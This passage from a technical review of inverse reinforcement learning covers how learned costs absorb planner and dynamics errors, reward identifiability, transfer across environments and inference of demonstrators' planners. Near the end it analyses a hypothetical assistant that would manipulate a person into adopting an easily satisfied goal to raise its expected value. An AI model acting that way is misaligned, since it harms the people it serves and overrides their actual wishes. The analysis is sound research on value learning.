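The remedy for a wrong dynamics model is to fit one cost to demonstrations from several environments with different dynamics. In the drone example, when the fit compares commands, the fitted target equals the modelled wind minus the real wind. With a windless model, the target is −0.5 on a day with a wind of 0.5 and 0 on a calm day, so no single target fits both days and the engineer can see that the model is wrong. If the model instead understates the wind by 0.5 on both days, a target of −0.5 fits both perfectly, so the environments have to differ in the part of the dynamics that the model gets wrong.

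Even with a correct model, one environment leaves the reward open. Xu and colleagues extend an earlier formula for every reward that makes a demonstrator's actions optimal:

R(s, a) = V(s) − γ Σ_{s′} P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) − ζ(s, a).

Here P contains the transition probabilities, V is any function of the state, and ζ is zero for the actions the demonstrator takes and at least zero for the others. If the demonstrator follows a softmax rule of known strength, the action probabilities determine the last term, and only V remains free, with one number for each state. A second environment has a different P, which adds a second equation that the reward must satisfy. In the best case, only a constant added to every reward remains undetermined, and this constant doesn't affect any choice in a task without an end. Several environments also help when the planner has a short horizon, because the long-run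 value that the cost would have to include differs between them.

Earlier work expressed the best case as a condition on the rank of a matrix built from the two sets of dynamics. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that this condition is too weak when the data are finite. Their counterexample has two states, and the demonstrator receives a reward of 1 in one of them. Actions have no effect on the next state in the first environment, and one action has an effect of size β in the second. The rank condition holds for any β above zero. But if β is tiny, the demonstrator is almost indifferent between the actions, so even the exact opposite of the true reward explains both sets of demonstrations almost perfectly. In a third environment, where an action can lead out of the good state, optimizing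 that reversed reward loses about 4.81 in total discounted reward.

They therefore replace the yes-or-no condition with an angle. For each environment, the reward changes that leave behaviour unchanged form a flat space, and principal angles describe how two such spaces lie relative to each other. The smallest angle is always zero, because both spaces contain the constants. If the next one, θ₂, is also small, some other change to the reward is almost invisible in both environments. Suppose both demonstrators come within ε̂ of the best possible score under the recovered reward. A policy that is optimal for that reward in any other environment then falls short on the true reward by at most

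ε̂ / [η σ sin²(θ₂ / 2)].

The constants η and σ describe how behaviour and reward respond to each other. Reducing θ₂ from 60 to 6 degrees makes the bound about 90 times larger.

With a single demonstrator, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour can guarantee transfer only to similar dynamics. Their bound in this case includes a term that grows with the largest angle between the old and new environments, and more demonstrations do not reduce that term.

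Both theorems assume a finite number of states, demonstrators who share one reward and choose somewhat randomly in a known way, and starting conditions that reach every state. The constants are also enormous. With two states, two actions, γ = 0.9, rewards up to 1 and the usual entropy bonus at weight 1, the two-environment bound multiplies ε̂ by more than 10¹⁵. The theorem is therefore more useful for choosing environments than for predicting the loss. In the paper's grid tests, demonstrators faced winds from two directions, and the learned reward was then tested with wind from a third direction or in calm air with the actions relabelled. It transferred better when stronger winds had made the angle larger.

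Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, let the learner choose where the demonstrator performs next. Each environment has an information matrix, which is large for changes in the reward that would noticeably change the best behaviour there. The learner cycles through all the environments until it has a rough estimate of the reward, then repeatedly picks the one that would add the most information relative to what it has collected. After the initial cycling, the worst loss across the available environments shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the number of demonstrations, at a rate that does not depend on the number of environments. For an environment outside the set, a further loss remains if its best behaviour depends on parts of the reward that no available environment reveals.

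In one test, Villin and colleagues gave the learner ten random environments with 20 states each, and it collected 100 demonstrations. They then used the learned reward in 1,000 unseen environments. The table gives the worst loss, multiplied by 100, for a training set whose environments all differed strongly from one another and for one whose environments differed unevenly.

| How the learner chose environments | Evenly diverse set | Unevenly diverse set |
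|---|---|---|
| By information from the start | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| In turn, then by information | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| In turn throughout | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| One environment only | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| One environment, copying actions | 15.05 | 20.01 |

Most of the gain in the evenly diverse set comes from using several environments, while choosing them well matters more in the uneven set. A reward learned in one environment transferred worse than simply copying the demonstrator, which weakens the usual argument that rewards transfer better than policies. In a test with 100 random mazes, choosing mazes by information needed 20 demonstrations to reach the loss that taking them in turn reached with 100. The information-based method often picked mazes where the goal was unreachable, because a demonstrator who wanders evenly in such a maze shows that all the reachable cells are worth the same.

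The best-performing version skips the warm-up, so the proof does not cover it. More importantly for absorbed errors, the planners in both studies use the true dynamics of every environment. The guarantees in both studies extend to imperfect demonstrators through an added error term. A wrong model makes a good demonstrator look imperfect, so the guarantees would presumably extend to it in the same way, limiting the damage without removing it.

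### Inferring the demonstrator's planner

A better planner does not solve the problem if the demonstrator also plans badly. If a driver thinks only three steps ahead, a cost fitted with a fifteen-step planner will wrongly include a strong dislike of changing lanes. The fitting method then has to infer the demonstrator's planner together with the cost.

If both the weight w and the horizon h can vary in the lane example, overtaking the lorry requires w < h and staying behind the slightly slow car requires w > 0.25h, so every horizon fits with some weight. Suppose the demonstrator also meets two lorries that signal and leave the road, one after three steps and one after five, and waits for the first but overtakes the second. Every horizon of three steps or fewer now fails, and w has to lie between 3 and 5 whatever the horizon. The two extra demonstrations narrow the options because the demonstrator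 plans in the same way in every situation and the cost has only one adjustable number. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that without assumptions of this kind, behaviour alone cannot separate a planner from a reward.

Shah and colleagues tried to learn the planner from data. They simulated 12 demonstrators, consisting of six types and a noisy version of each. One type was optimal, two overvalued immediate rewards, one was short-sighted, one was overconfident about where its moves would lead, and one was underconfident about this. For the planner, they used a value iteration network, a neural network whose layers imitate the step-by-step calculation of long-run values. In one procedure, they trained the network to plan like the demonstrator on 7,000 grids with known rewards. They then froze the network and adjusted the rewards of 1,000 other grids until its output matched the demonstrator's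 behaviour on them. The other procedure needed no known rewards but assumed that the demonstrator was nearly optimal. They first trained the network to imitate an optimal planner, then adjusted the planner and rewards together.

The table shows how much of the possible true reward an optimal planner earned when it optimized each inferred reward. The last column shows how often the inferred planner and reward together predicted the optimal demonstrator's actions after the walls had moved.

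| Planner used in fitting | Reward, 12 demonstrators | Reward, optimal demonstrator | Actions predicted, optimal demonstrator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network, assumes optimal choices | 67.0% | 87.3% | 61.3% |
| Network, assumes noisy choices | 79.7% | 73.9% | 59.8% |
| Network, learned from known rewards | 89.5% | 86.9% | 62.0% |
| Network, learned jointly from an optimal start | 86.4% | 88.5% | 63.6% |
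| Network, learned jointly from scratch | 2.6% | 2.6% | 72.4% |
| Exact planner | 71.9% | 98.1% | 25.7% |

For the optimal demonstrator, joint learning from scratch gave the best predictions but a worthless reward, so anyone choosing a method by its fit to behaviour would have chosen that reward. The method that learned the best reward gave the worst predictions. Many cells have several equally good actions, which lowers the prediction scores.

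Shah and colleagues conclude that the loss from an approximate planner outweighs the benefit of learning the demonstrator's biases, but their averages are more favorable to learning than that. The exact planner beat the planner learned from known rewards on all six demonstrators without noise. When an otherwise optimal demonstrator chose noisily, however, the exact planner scored 8.7% and the learned planner scored 91.4%. An exact planner is the better choice only if its assumptions about the demonstrator are roughly right.

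Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Supervised Reward Inference*, use the same kind of data but leave the planner out. They train a network on tasks with known rewards to map behaviour directly to its reward. On the grids of Shah and colleagues, this method came close to the maximum for every type of demonstrator. It also worked on a pick-and-place task with a simulated robot arm, although the demonstrations only gestured towards the goal. A policy trained on the inferred reward covered on average 82% of the distance to the goal, compared with 90% for one trained on the true reward.

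The training targets are true rewards, so the fit involves no planner whose errors it could absorb. But the method needs a lot of labelled data. The main experiments used 1,280 tasks, each with 100 demonstrations and 10,000 states labelled with their reward. Recordings of ordinary drivers do not come with such labels. New behaviour must also come from the same kind of demonstrator as in training. When the labelled states did not cover every state a new policy could reach, the inferred reward sometimes had false optima that the policy could exploit.

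Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023), in *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, assume that they know which search procedure the demonstrator uses, but not how long it runs. The running time is a hidden budget b, and the probability of an action averages over its possible values:

π(a | s) = Σ_b p(b) π(a | s; R, b).

Fitting the model means estimating the reward R and the distribution p(b) together. This is computationally practical if the search can stop at any time and still return an answer, because one run to the largest budget also produces the answers for every smaller one. The model can explain someone who prefers a distant goal but heads for a nearer one when the route to the distant goal is hard to find. A model that only adds noise to perfect planning can't explain this because it doesn't account for how difficult the search is.

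In simulated mazes with five exits, the method recovered search depths of 1, 2, 5, 10 and 20 almost exactly. It predicted 44% of the agents' next moves, compared with 20% for a model with adjustable noise and 16% for a model with a fixed depth of 20. Jacob and colleagues attribute the remaining mistakes to the inferred rewards, so knowing the planner was not enough to determine the cost. These results come from agents that used exactly the search procedure the model assumed.

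For human players, the gains in prediction were small or absent. In chess, the method predicted 44.2% of moves, against 43.8% for a model that adjusted how the search explores instead of how long it runs. The inferred budgets rose with the players' ratings and the time they had, which suggests they measure something real. But Jacob and colleagues learned the values of chess positions beforehand and kept them fixed, so the experiment did not test inferring values and budgets together. In a game of describing colours, the method did slightly better than a model with adjustable noise when the researchers grouped players by skill (84.0% against 83.9%) and worse when they grouped rounds by difficulty (82.7% against 83.5%).

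Later work has made the assumed planner more detailed. Kim and colleagues let the depth of planning change from moment to moment, though on the highway their measure of how it changes near another car was poorly reproducible between training runs. Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, infer biases in what a person pays attention to. *Rational Inverse Reasoning* (2025) describes a robot that infers a person's intention as a short program, by inverting a planner that can be imperfect in both the order of its steps and the details of its movements. Each extension adds another way to explain an action without changing the cost. That is right if people do plan this way, but an extension that is too flexible can treat what the demonstrator wanted as planner error.

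### Holding out a planner

None of these remedies guarantees a cost free of absorbed errors, so the learned cost still needs testing. Engineers can test it with a planner they did not use to fit it or to choose features, horizons or stopping times. They already hold out some demonstrations in the same way to detect overfitting to the data.

Let A be the planner used in fitting, B the held-out planner, C the true cost and Ĉ the learned one. Write J(P, C) for the true cost of the behaviour that planner P produces when it uses the cost C. In a simulation where C is known, the engineer runs both costs with both planners from the same starting states and reports

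loss with the fitting planner = J(A, Ĉ) − J(A, C),

loss with the held-out planner = J(B, Ĉ) − J(B, C).

The second number is the performance lost by using the learned cost instead of the true one after the swap. In the lane example, the first number is −11 and the second is 0.25, or about 3% of the best possible cost. The engineer should report both, because their difference of 11.25 mostly reflects how badly the three-step planner does with the true cost.

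The experiments of Shah and colleagues come close to this design. They used an optimal planner that was not involved in fitting rewards through the network, and its score with the true reward is defined as 100%. When the demonstrator was optimal, the planner scored 13.1 points lower with the reward inferred through the network that had learned from known rewards. To complete the test, they would also have needed to run that network with the true and the inferred rewards and score its behaviour in the same way.

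To find out which fault the cost absorbed, the new planner should differ from the original in one respect at a time. The first test can use a longer horizon with the same solver, the second a better solver with the same horizon, and the third a corrected model. Repeating the fit with different random seeds shows how much of the drop in performance is due to chance. Refitting with demonstrations from states that only the new planner reaches helps to rule out gaps in the data.

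With recordings of real people, C is unknown. The engineer can still compare how well A and B reproduce held-out demonstrations with the learned cost, but B may do worse only because it plans differently from the demonstrator. A test in simulation is more informative. The engineer picks a plausible cost, generates demonstrations from it with a strong planner, fits a new cost to them through A, and measures both losses. Kim and colleagues ran this kind of check on their depth measure. They recovered the order of the participants from simulated behaviour with a correlation of 0.90, but they kept the policies fixed, so they did not test the reward.

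The held-out planner also has to differ enough from the one used in learning. The weight of 2, learned with three steps of lookahead, reproduces both original demonstrations at every horizon from three to seven steps. It first fails at nine, where staying behind the slightly slow car costs 2.25 and overtaking costs 2. An engineer who held out a five-step planner would measure no loss relative to the true cost and might then install the weight in a car that plans fifteen steps ahead.

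## Whether a learned cost states what the demonstrator wants

An engineer who installs the learned weight of 2 in a car that plans fifteen steps ahead is reading the cost as the driver's preference. This makes sense only if the weight describes the driver, because nothing else about the fit carries over to the new planner. The engineer could instead read the cost as a controller setting, a number that makes one particular planner behave well.

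### A preference or a controller setting

Researchers read a learned reward as a preference mainly because they expect it to transfer better than a policy. Arora and Doshi describe the reward as a succinct form of an agent's preferences, which another agent with the same goals and surroundings can use unchanged. They expect the reward to remain a useful basis if the new agent's problem differs mildly, for instance by having additional states. In a well-known example from their survey, researchers learned an expert helicopter pilot's preferences over 24 features from recorded flights, then used reinforcement learning on the learned reward to teach a remote-controlled helicopter advanced manoeuvres.

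Arora and Doshi also report a difficulty that Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell noticed when they formally introduced the problem in 2000. Many rewards explain the same recordings, including one that is zero everywhere. Under that reward all actions are equally good, so whatever the demonstrator did was optimal. The zero reward is as succinct as a reward can be, and it fits any behaviour in any environment, so being compact and portable doesn't show that a reward is the right one.

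A learned cost can be read as a controller setting, which an engineer adjusts until the machine behaves well. On this reading, only the behaviour matters. Bravo-Palacios and colleagues tuned their racing car this way, and they had no demonstrator whose wishes the weights could have described. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) say that a faithful match to the demonstrator's intentions is crucial for understanding what someone wants, but not for imitation.

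When the planner changes, someone who regards the learned cost as a setting retunes it, while someone who regards it as the demonstrator's preference keeps it. Retuning is safer, but it requires a measure of good behaviour. If that measure is closeness to the demonstrations, retuning will lead the new planner to repeat the demonstrator's mistakes, which a cost that captured what the demonstrator wants would let it avoid.

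### One behaviour, many planner–reward pairs

Armstrong and Mindermann model a person as a pair (p, R), where R is the reward and the planner p is a function that turns any reward into a policy. The planner includes all the person's foresight, biases and mistakes. Even an observer who knows the person's policy π perfectly cannot determine R from π alone, because a planner that ignores its input and always returns π satisfies p(R) = π for every R.

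Three absurd pairs fit the driver who overtakes the lorry and stays behind the slightly slow car:

- The driver wants nothing, and the planner produces these manoeuvres whatever the reward.
- The driver wants only to perform exactly these actions, each of which earns a reward of 1, and the planner picks the action with the highest immediate reward.
- The driver loses 1 for each of these actions, and the planner picks the action with the lowest immediate reward.

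Any pair of reward and planner, including the right one, also has a counterpart that produces the same behaviour. The counterpart's reward has the opposite sign, and its planner plans for the opposite of the reward it is given, so the two reversals cancel. In this version, the driver enjoys losing time behind lorries but always acts to avoid it.

Ordinary cost learning can produce the pair that rewards the driver's own actions. Jain and colleagues describe a nearly identical extreme case, in which the cost is the distance from the ideal actions.

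Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring simple explanations, the usual defence against absurd ones, fails here. They measure the complexity of a planner-reward pair by the length of the shortest program that outputs it. Given a program for any pair that fits, a few more lines can apply the planner to the reward and produce the policy π. A few more lines then produce any of the absurd pairs, because "return π whatever the reward" is a short instruction once π is available. Each absurd pair is therefore at most a few lines longer than the shortest pair that fits. The mirror image of the right pair is also about as short as the pair itself, since it needs only two extra minus signs.

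The proof requires a programming language in which these operations are short. The result would fail in a language where the single character 0 stands for the right pair and every other pair takes a million characters. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages as unreasonable, although there is no agreed definition of a reasonable language. Limiting the complexity of the planner alone, or of the reward alone, does not help, because in each absurd pair either the planner or the reward is trivial. Counting running time as well as length doesn't help much either.

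The argument so far shows that the absurd pairs are nearly as simple as any pair that fits, but Armstrong and Mindermann only conjecture that the right pair is more complicated. One reason to believe it is that the right pair would have to encode the size of every bias in people's choices. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, apparently more for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about which choices are mistakes, and sometimes change their minds, so a particular division into wishes and mistakes contains information that the behaviour lacks. Philosophers and economists have also long searched for a simple recipe for making that division, without finding one.

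These points show that the right pair is complicated, but the conjecture holds only if the pair is more complicated than the shortest program for the behaviour, and human behaviour is complicated too. If people act by planning for what they want, the shortest program that reproduces their behaviour may contain those wants and plans. In the lane example, one weight and a fifteen-step search predict what the driver does behind any slow vehicle, with far less code than a list of situations and actions. An absurd pair would need the same weight and search to compute π, plus a line or two to disguise them.

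Even then, the right pair would be simpler than the others by only those few lines. More recordings could not increase that difference, because all the pairs predict exactly the same behaviour. The mirror image is the hardest to dismiss, because it is about as complex as the right pair whether or not the conjecture is true.

### How far modest assumptions go

Armstrong and Mindermann still think the task may be possible. People often agree about each other's wishes and mistakes, so they must share assumptions that they did not learn from observation. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions and hope that a minimal set of them, with enough data, will determine the rest.

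In the lane example, once the driver had also met the two lorries that leave the road, the weight had to lie between 3 and 5, whatever the driver's horizon. This inference assumed that the driver prefers lower costs, plans the same way every time, and cares only about lost time and lane changes. These assumptions were enough to exclude all the absurd pairs, but none of them comes from the recordings, and if one is false, the result can be wrong. For example, if the driver also dislikes overtaking a signalling vehicle, waiting behind a signalling lorry no longer shows that the weight is above 3.

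Shah and colleagues found a similar benefit in simulation, where rewards learned together with the planner were almost useless unless the planner started nearly optimal.

Skalse and Abate work out how wrong the assumed planner can be. Suppose the learner has unlimited data, knows the dynamics and the discount factor, and assumes that the demonstrator follows the softmax rule. Even if the demonstrator doesn't follow that rule, the learned reward has the same best policies as the true one, as long as the demonstrator takes every action occasionally and the best ones most often. For the learned reward to rank all policies correctly, the demonstrator must follow the softmax rule, although the learner can be wrong about how noisy the choices are. By their definition, a learner that assumes perfectly optimal choices tolerates no error.

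The softmax learner's tolerance is less useful than it sounds, because a program that copied the demonstrator's most frequent action in each state would also find the best behaviour, without inferring any preference. Inferring a preference is useful for what it implies in other situations, but the guarantees don't cover those.

### Other dynamics or another discount factor

Even a learner that models the demonstrator's planning perfectly can return a reward that fails in a new environment. Skalse and Abate prove this for the three most common models of behaviour: optimal choice, softmax choice, and a variant of softmax in which the demonstrator also values keeping its actions varied. In the original environment, unlimited data from either softmax model are enough to learn a reward that ranks policies as the true reward does. But if the dynamics change in even one state, then whatever the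 true reward is, the rewards that fit the demonstrations include two that rank policies in opposite orders in the new environment.

The proof relies on rewards that depend on where an action leads. When an action has several possible outcomes, its expected reward is the average of their rewards, weighted by probability, so shifting reward from one outcome to another changes nothing as long as that average stays the same. New dynamics change the probabilities and therefore the average.

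Skalse and Abate illustrate this with a robot on a slippery grid. Each move takes the robot straight ahead or along one of the two neighbouring diagonals, each with probability one third. The numbers below fit their example.

| Movement | Reward A | Reward B |
|---|---|---|
| Straight right | 1 | −1 |
| Diagonally right | 1 | 2 |
| Straight left | −1 | 1 |
| Diagonally left | −1 | −2 |
| Straight up or down | 0 | 0 |

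On the slippery grid, choosing "right" earns an average of 1 under both rewards, "left" earns −1, and "up" or "down" earns 0, so no demonstration there can distinguish A from B. On a dry grid, where every move goes straight, the robot goes right under A and left under B.

Changing the discount factor has the same effect, provided that actions influence the next state somewhere. Here the cause is potential-based shaping, which leaves behaviour unchanged only at the discount factor for which someone calculated it. Suppose a robot can go straight to a goal for a reward of 0.8, or pass through a waypoint, which earns 0 on arrival and 1 at the goal one step later. At γ = 0.9 the detour is worth 0.9, so the robot takes it. Now add 0.9X to the reward for reaching the waypoint and subtract X from the reward for moving on to the goal. At γ = 0.9 the detour is worth

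0.9X + 0.9(1 − X) = 0.9,

as before, so no demonstration can reveal X. At γ = 0.95 the detour is worth 0.95 − 0.05X, which falls below 0.8 once X exceeds 3. The robot then goes straight to the goal, although the true reward favours the detour even more strongly than before.

Skalse and Abate show a similar result for a learner that fits the reward with a slightly wrong dynamics model or discount factor. However small the mistake, the distance between the learned reward and the true one is not guaranteed to be below 0.5, and two rewards that far apart have almost nothing in common. The dynamics model and the discount factor both belong to the planner, so these theorems cover two kinds of planner swap, but they don't cover a solver that stops early or gets stuck in a local optimum.

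### What the lack of a guarantee implies

The theorems prove that some reward that fits will fail after the change, but not that a fitting method will return it. In the waypoint example, a hidden X does harm only if it is above 3 at γ = 0.95, or above 11 at γ = 0.91. Rewards of that size would be odd in a task whose true rewards are at most 1, and a penalty on large weights would discourage them. On the grid, reward B sends the robot the right way until moves go straight more than two thirds of the time. In both examples, the smaller the change, the more extreme a reward has to be to do harm.

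Skalse and Abate consider which assumptions could restore a guarantee. Any assumption about the kind of true reward must also limit which rewards the learner can return, because every true reward shares its demonstrations with some very different ones. If all rewards depend only on the state and the action, for instance, nobody can shift reward between outcomes, and the theorem about new dynamics no longer applies.

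That restriction achieves less than it seems to. A reward on states and actions can still contain the term γ E_old[Φ(s′)] − Φ(s) for any function Φ of the state, where E_old averages over the old dynamics. This term is invisible in the old environment. In the new one, once the harmless shaping drops out, it leaves

γ (E_old[Φ(s′)] − E_new[Φ(s′)]).

This has the same form as the error that a cost absorbs from a wrong dynamics model, with Φ in place of V*.

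Skalse and Abate also outline a probabilistic version. Suppose the true reward belongs to some set of plausible rewards with probability 1 − δ, and the learner returns a member of that set whenever one fits. Any guarantee that holds within the set then holds with probability 1 − δ. They leave more specific results to later work.

Experiments so far have given mixed results on how often transfer fails in practice. The rewards that Villin and colleagues learned in a single environment transferred worse than copied actions. Baert and colleagues moved constraint costs from a simulated ant to other bodies, and the best of those costs remained useful.

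### Whose mistakes turn into preferences

A wrong assumption about planning distorts the cost in a direction that depends on whether the demonstrator or the learner's planner plans better. In the lane example, a driver with the same true weight of 4 overtakes the lorry when planning fifteen steps ahead but follows it to the end when planning only three. The driver stays behind the slightly slow car in both cases.

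| Driver looks ahead | Learner's planner looks ahead | Weights that fit |
|---|---|---|
| 15 steps | 3 steps | 0.75 to 3 |
| 15 steps | 15 steps | 3.75 to 15 |
| 3 steps | 3 steps | above 3 |
| 3 steps | 15 steps | above 15 |

A short-sighted learner infers that the far-sighted driver is unusually tolerant of lane changes. A learner that wrongly assumes the short-sighted driver plans well infers a dislike of lane changes at least 3.75 times as strong as the real one. When the learner and the driver have the same foresight, the true weight fits the driver's behavior, but so do others. For example, a weight of 100 also reproduces the short-sighted driver's behavior when used with a three-step planner.

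In a 2017 essay on misspecified models, Steinhardt and Evans describe a person who spends 99 days on a boring task to reach an important goal on day 100. A learner that misses the goal infers that the person enjoys boring tasks, and predicts 99% of the days correctly. A learner that accounts for the goal could reach 100%, but minor errors in its model of how the work leads to the goal would bring it below 99%. Choosing the more accurate learner would then select the wrong preference.

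Giving the planner a longer horizon does not fix this if the recordings are short. Steinhardt and Evans expect data to be mostly brief snapshots of many people, with far fewer long records of any one person. Even the long records have gaps. They may show a student reading course notes online most days, but not the exam or the internship that followed. Similarly, in a ten-second recording, a driver who moves over early for an exit two kilometres away looks like someone who prefers the slow lane.

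Steinhardt and Evans give the example of Alice, a short-sighted demonstrator who has nine days to finish a tedious task. Doing the work has a cost of 1 and later brings a reward R, which shrinks very slightly with each day of delay. If she were fully rational, she would do the work on the first day or never. Instead, she waits until the last possible day. Steinhardt and Evans inferred R with a learner that assumes rational choice plus some noise. After six days of waiting, the learner assigned a very high probability to R being less than 1, which would mean that Alice does not care about the task. Once she did the work, the learner attributed the whole sequence to noise, and its final estimate of R was only slightly higher than its estimate before any data.

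They also tried a learner that allows for hyperbolic discounting, in which people give extra weight to whatever is immediate and so keep planning to start tomorrow. That learner never became confident that Alice did not care. It had to infer whether and how strongly she discounts, so allowing for the possibility was enough to avoid the false conclusion.

Missing information has similar effects to missing foresight. If someone walks to a café that has already closed, a learner that assumes they knew it was closed may infer that they like walking.

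The two mismatches can also occur together. A human driver may look further ahead than a car that plans five seconds ahead, but judge the speed of oncoming traffic less accurately. The learned cost then contains corrections for both the car's short horizon and the driver's misjudgement. These may push the same weight in opposite directions, so the weight can look reasonable even though it contains two errors.

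### What is at stake with a stronger planner

A weak planner limits the harm a wrong cost can do, because it finds only some of the plans the cost favours. In Jain and colleagues' merging scene, the reduced collision penalty helps a local solver reach a safe plan, but a planner that compares every plan might choose a collision.

In the lane example, a fifteen-step planner with the weight of 2 overtakes just one time too many. With a weight above 15, learned by assuming that a short-sighted driver planned well, it follows the lorry to the end, repeating the driver's mistake even though it plans far enough ahead to avoid it. But if the learner accounts for the driver's short-sightedness and recovers the true weight of 4, the planner overtakes the lorry, and its true cost is 11 lower than the driver's. Someone who treats every learned cost as only a setting gives up this improvement.

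Steinhardt and Evans are concerned with a much larger change of planner. Researchers, most notably Stuart Russell, have proposed using IRL to teach AI systems human values, and those systems may eventually be far more powerful than any person and act on a far broader scale. People would fit the reward to human behaviour using available models of planning, and a much stronger planner would then act on it. If a system had concluded from six days of waiting that Alice does not care about her work, it would have no reason to help her finish it.

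A planner that can influence people raises a further problem. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine an assistant that is almost sure of a person's reward R, but gives a small probability ε to the idea that whatever the person pursues after being influenced is also what the person truly wants. Let Rᵃ be the goal that the assistant could induce. Leaving a fully rational person alone has the value V(R), while inducing Rᵃ has the expected value

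ε V(Rᵃ) + (1 − ε) V_R(πᵃ),

where V(Rᵃ) is the most that anyone can earn under Rᵃ, and V_R(πᵃ) is what the induced behaviour earns under the original reward. The assistant can choose Rᵃ, so it can look for a goal that is very easy to satisfy. Suppose ε is 1%, V(R) is 5, V(Rᵃ) is 100 and V_R(πᵃ) is 4.5. Inducing the new goal then has an expected value of about 5.46, and the assistant does it. Armstrong and Mindermann see a mild form of this in manipulative advertising, when a program concludes from the resulting sales that people really like the product.

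### Evidence that would justify calling it a preference

Accurate prediction doesn't show that a learned cost matches what the demonstrator wants, because the absurd pairs of cost and planner also predict perfectly. The forum post *preferences as an instinctive stance* adds that people attribute preferences to others in order to satisfy those preferences, not to predict behavior better. The most useful evidence therefore comes from outside the recordings, or from situations chosen to distinguish what the demonstrator wants from errors in their planning.

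If the demonstrator is a program, the engineer can check the learned cost against its code. The long-horizon controller that Rickenbach and colleagues imitated penalises distance from the centre line equally on both sides, so when the learned cost is lower on one side of the track before a bend, that difference cannot be the controller's preference. In Armstrong and Mindermann's poker example, a player holds a full house, which only one unlikely hand would beat, and calls a very confident bet from her opponent. She may want the money and trust the odds, or she may want to flatter her opponent by letting him win, and take his confidence as a sign that he has the better hand. These opposite rewards lead to the same action. Her algorithm would show which reward she has, because one version estimates her chances from the cards and calls when they are good, and the other estimates them from her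 opponent's behaviour and calls when they are bad. This works only if the variables in the code mean what their names suggest, and a human brain has no named variables.

An engineer can give a human driver a choice that needs no planning by showing the driver two finished drives, one spent behind the lorry and one that overtakes it, and asking which was better. If a driver who never overtook prefers the drive that overtakes, the weight must be below 15, and following the lorry was a mistake. But such answers can be unreliable too. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which changing only the order of the questions changed how people assessed their own values.

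Steinhardt and Evans suggest focusing on predictions closely tied to the reward rather than on average accuracy. In the boring task, an observer would learn more from what the person does if the goal disappears on day 50 than from all the ordinary days before it. The person would carry on if they enjoyed the work and stop if they wanted the goal.

An engineer can check a single term in a learned cost by removing the suspected fault from the planner and fitting the cost again. The home heating controller, for example, learned a penalty on using its backup heater. If the penalty disappears when the engineer refits the cost with a more accurate heating model, it was offsetting an error in the old model. If it stays the same size across several models, horizons and solvers, it more likely reflects a preference, unless all those planners share a fault.

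Under the stated assumptions, the four lane demonstrations show that the driver would change lanes to avoid five steps behind a lorry but not to avoid three. They do not support a precise weight. The conclusion about the driver holds at every horizon that fits the driver's behaviour, so an engineer can use it to check any new planner. The weight of 2, which the three-step planner needed, fails this check with fifteen steps of lookahead, because the car would overtake a lorry that will leave the road after three steps.
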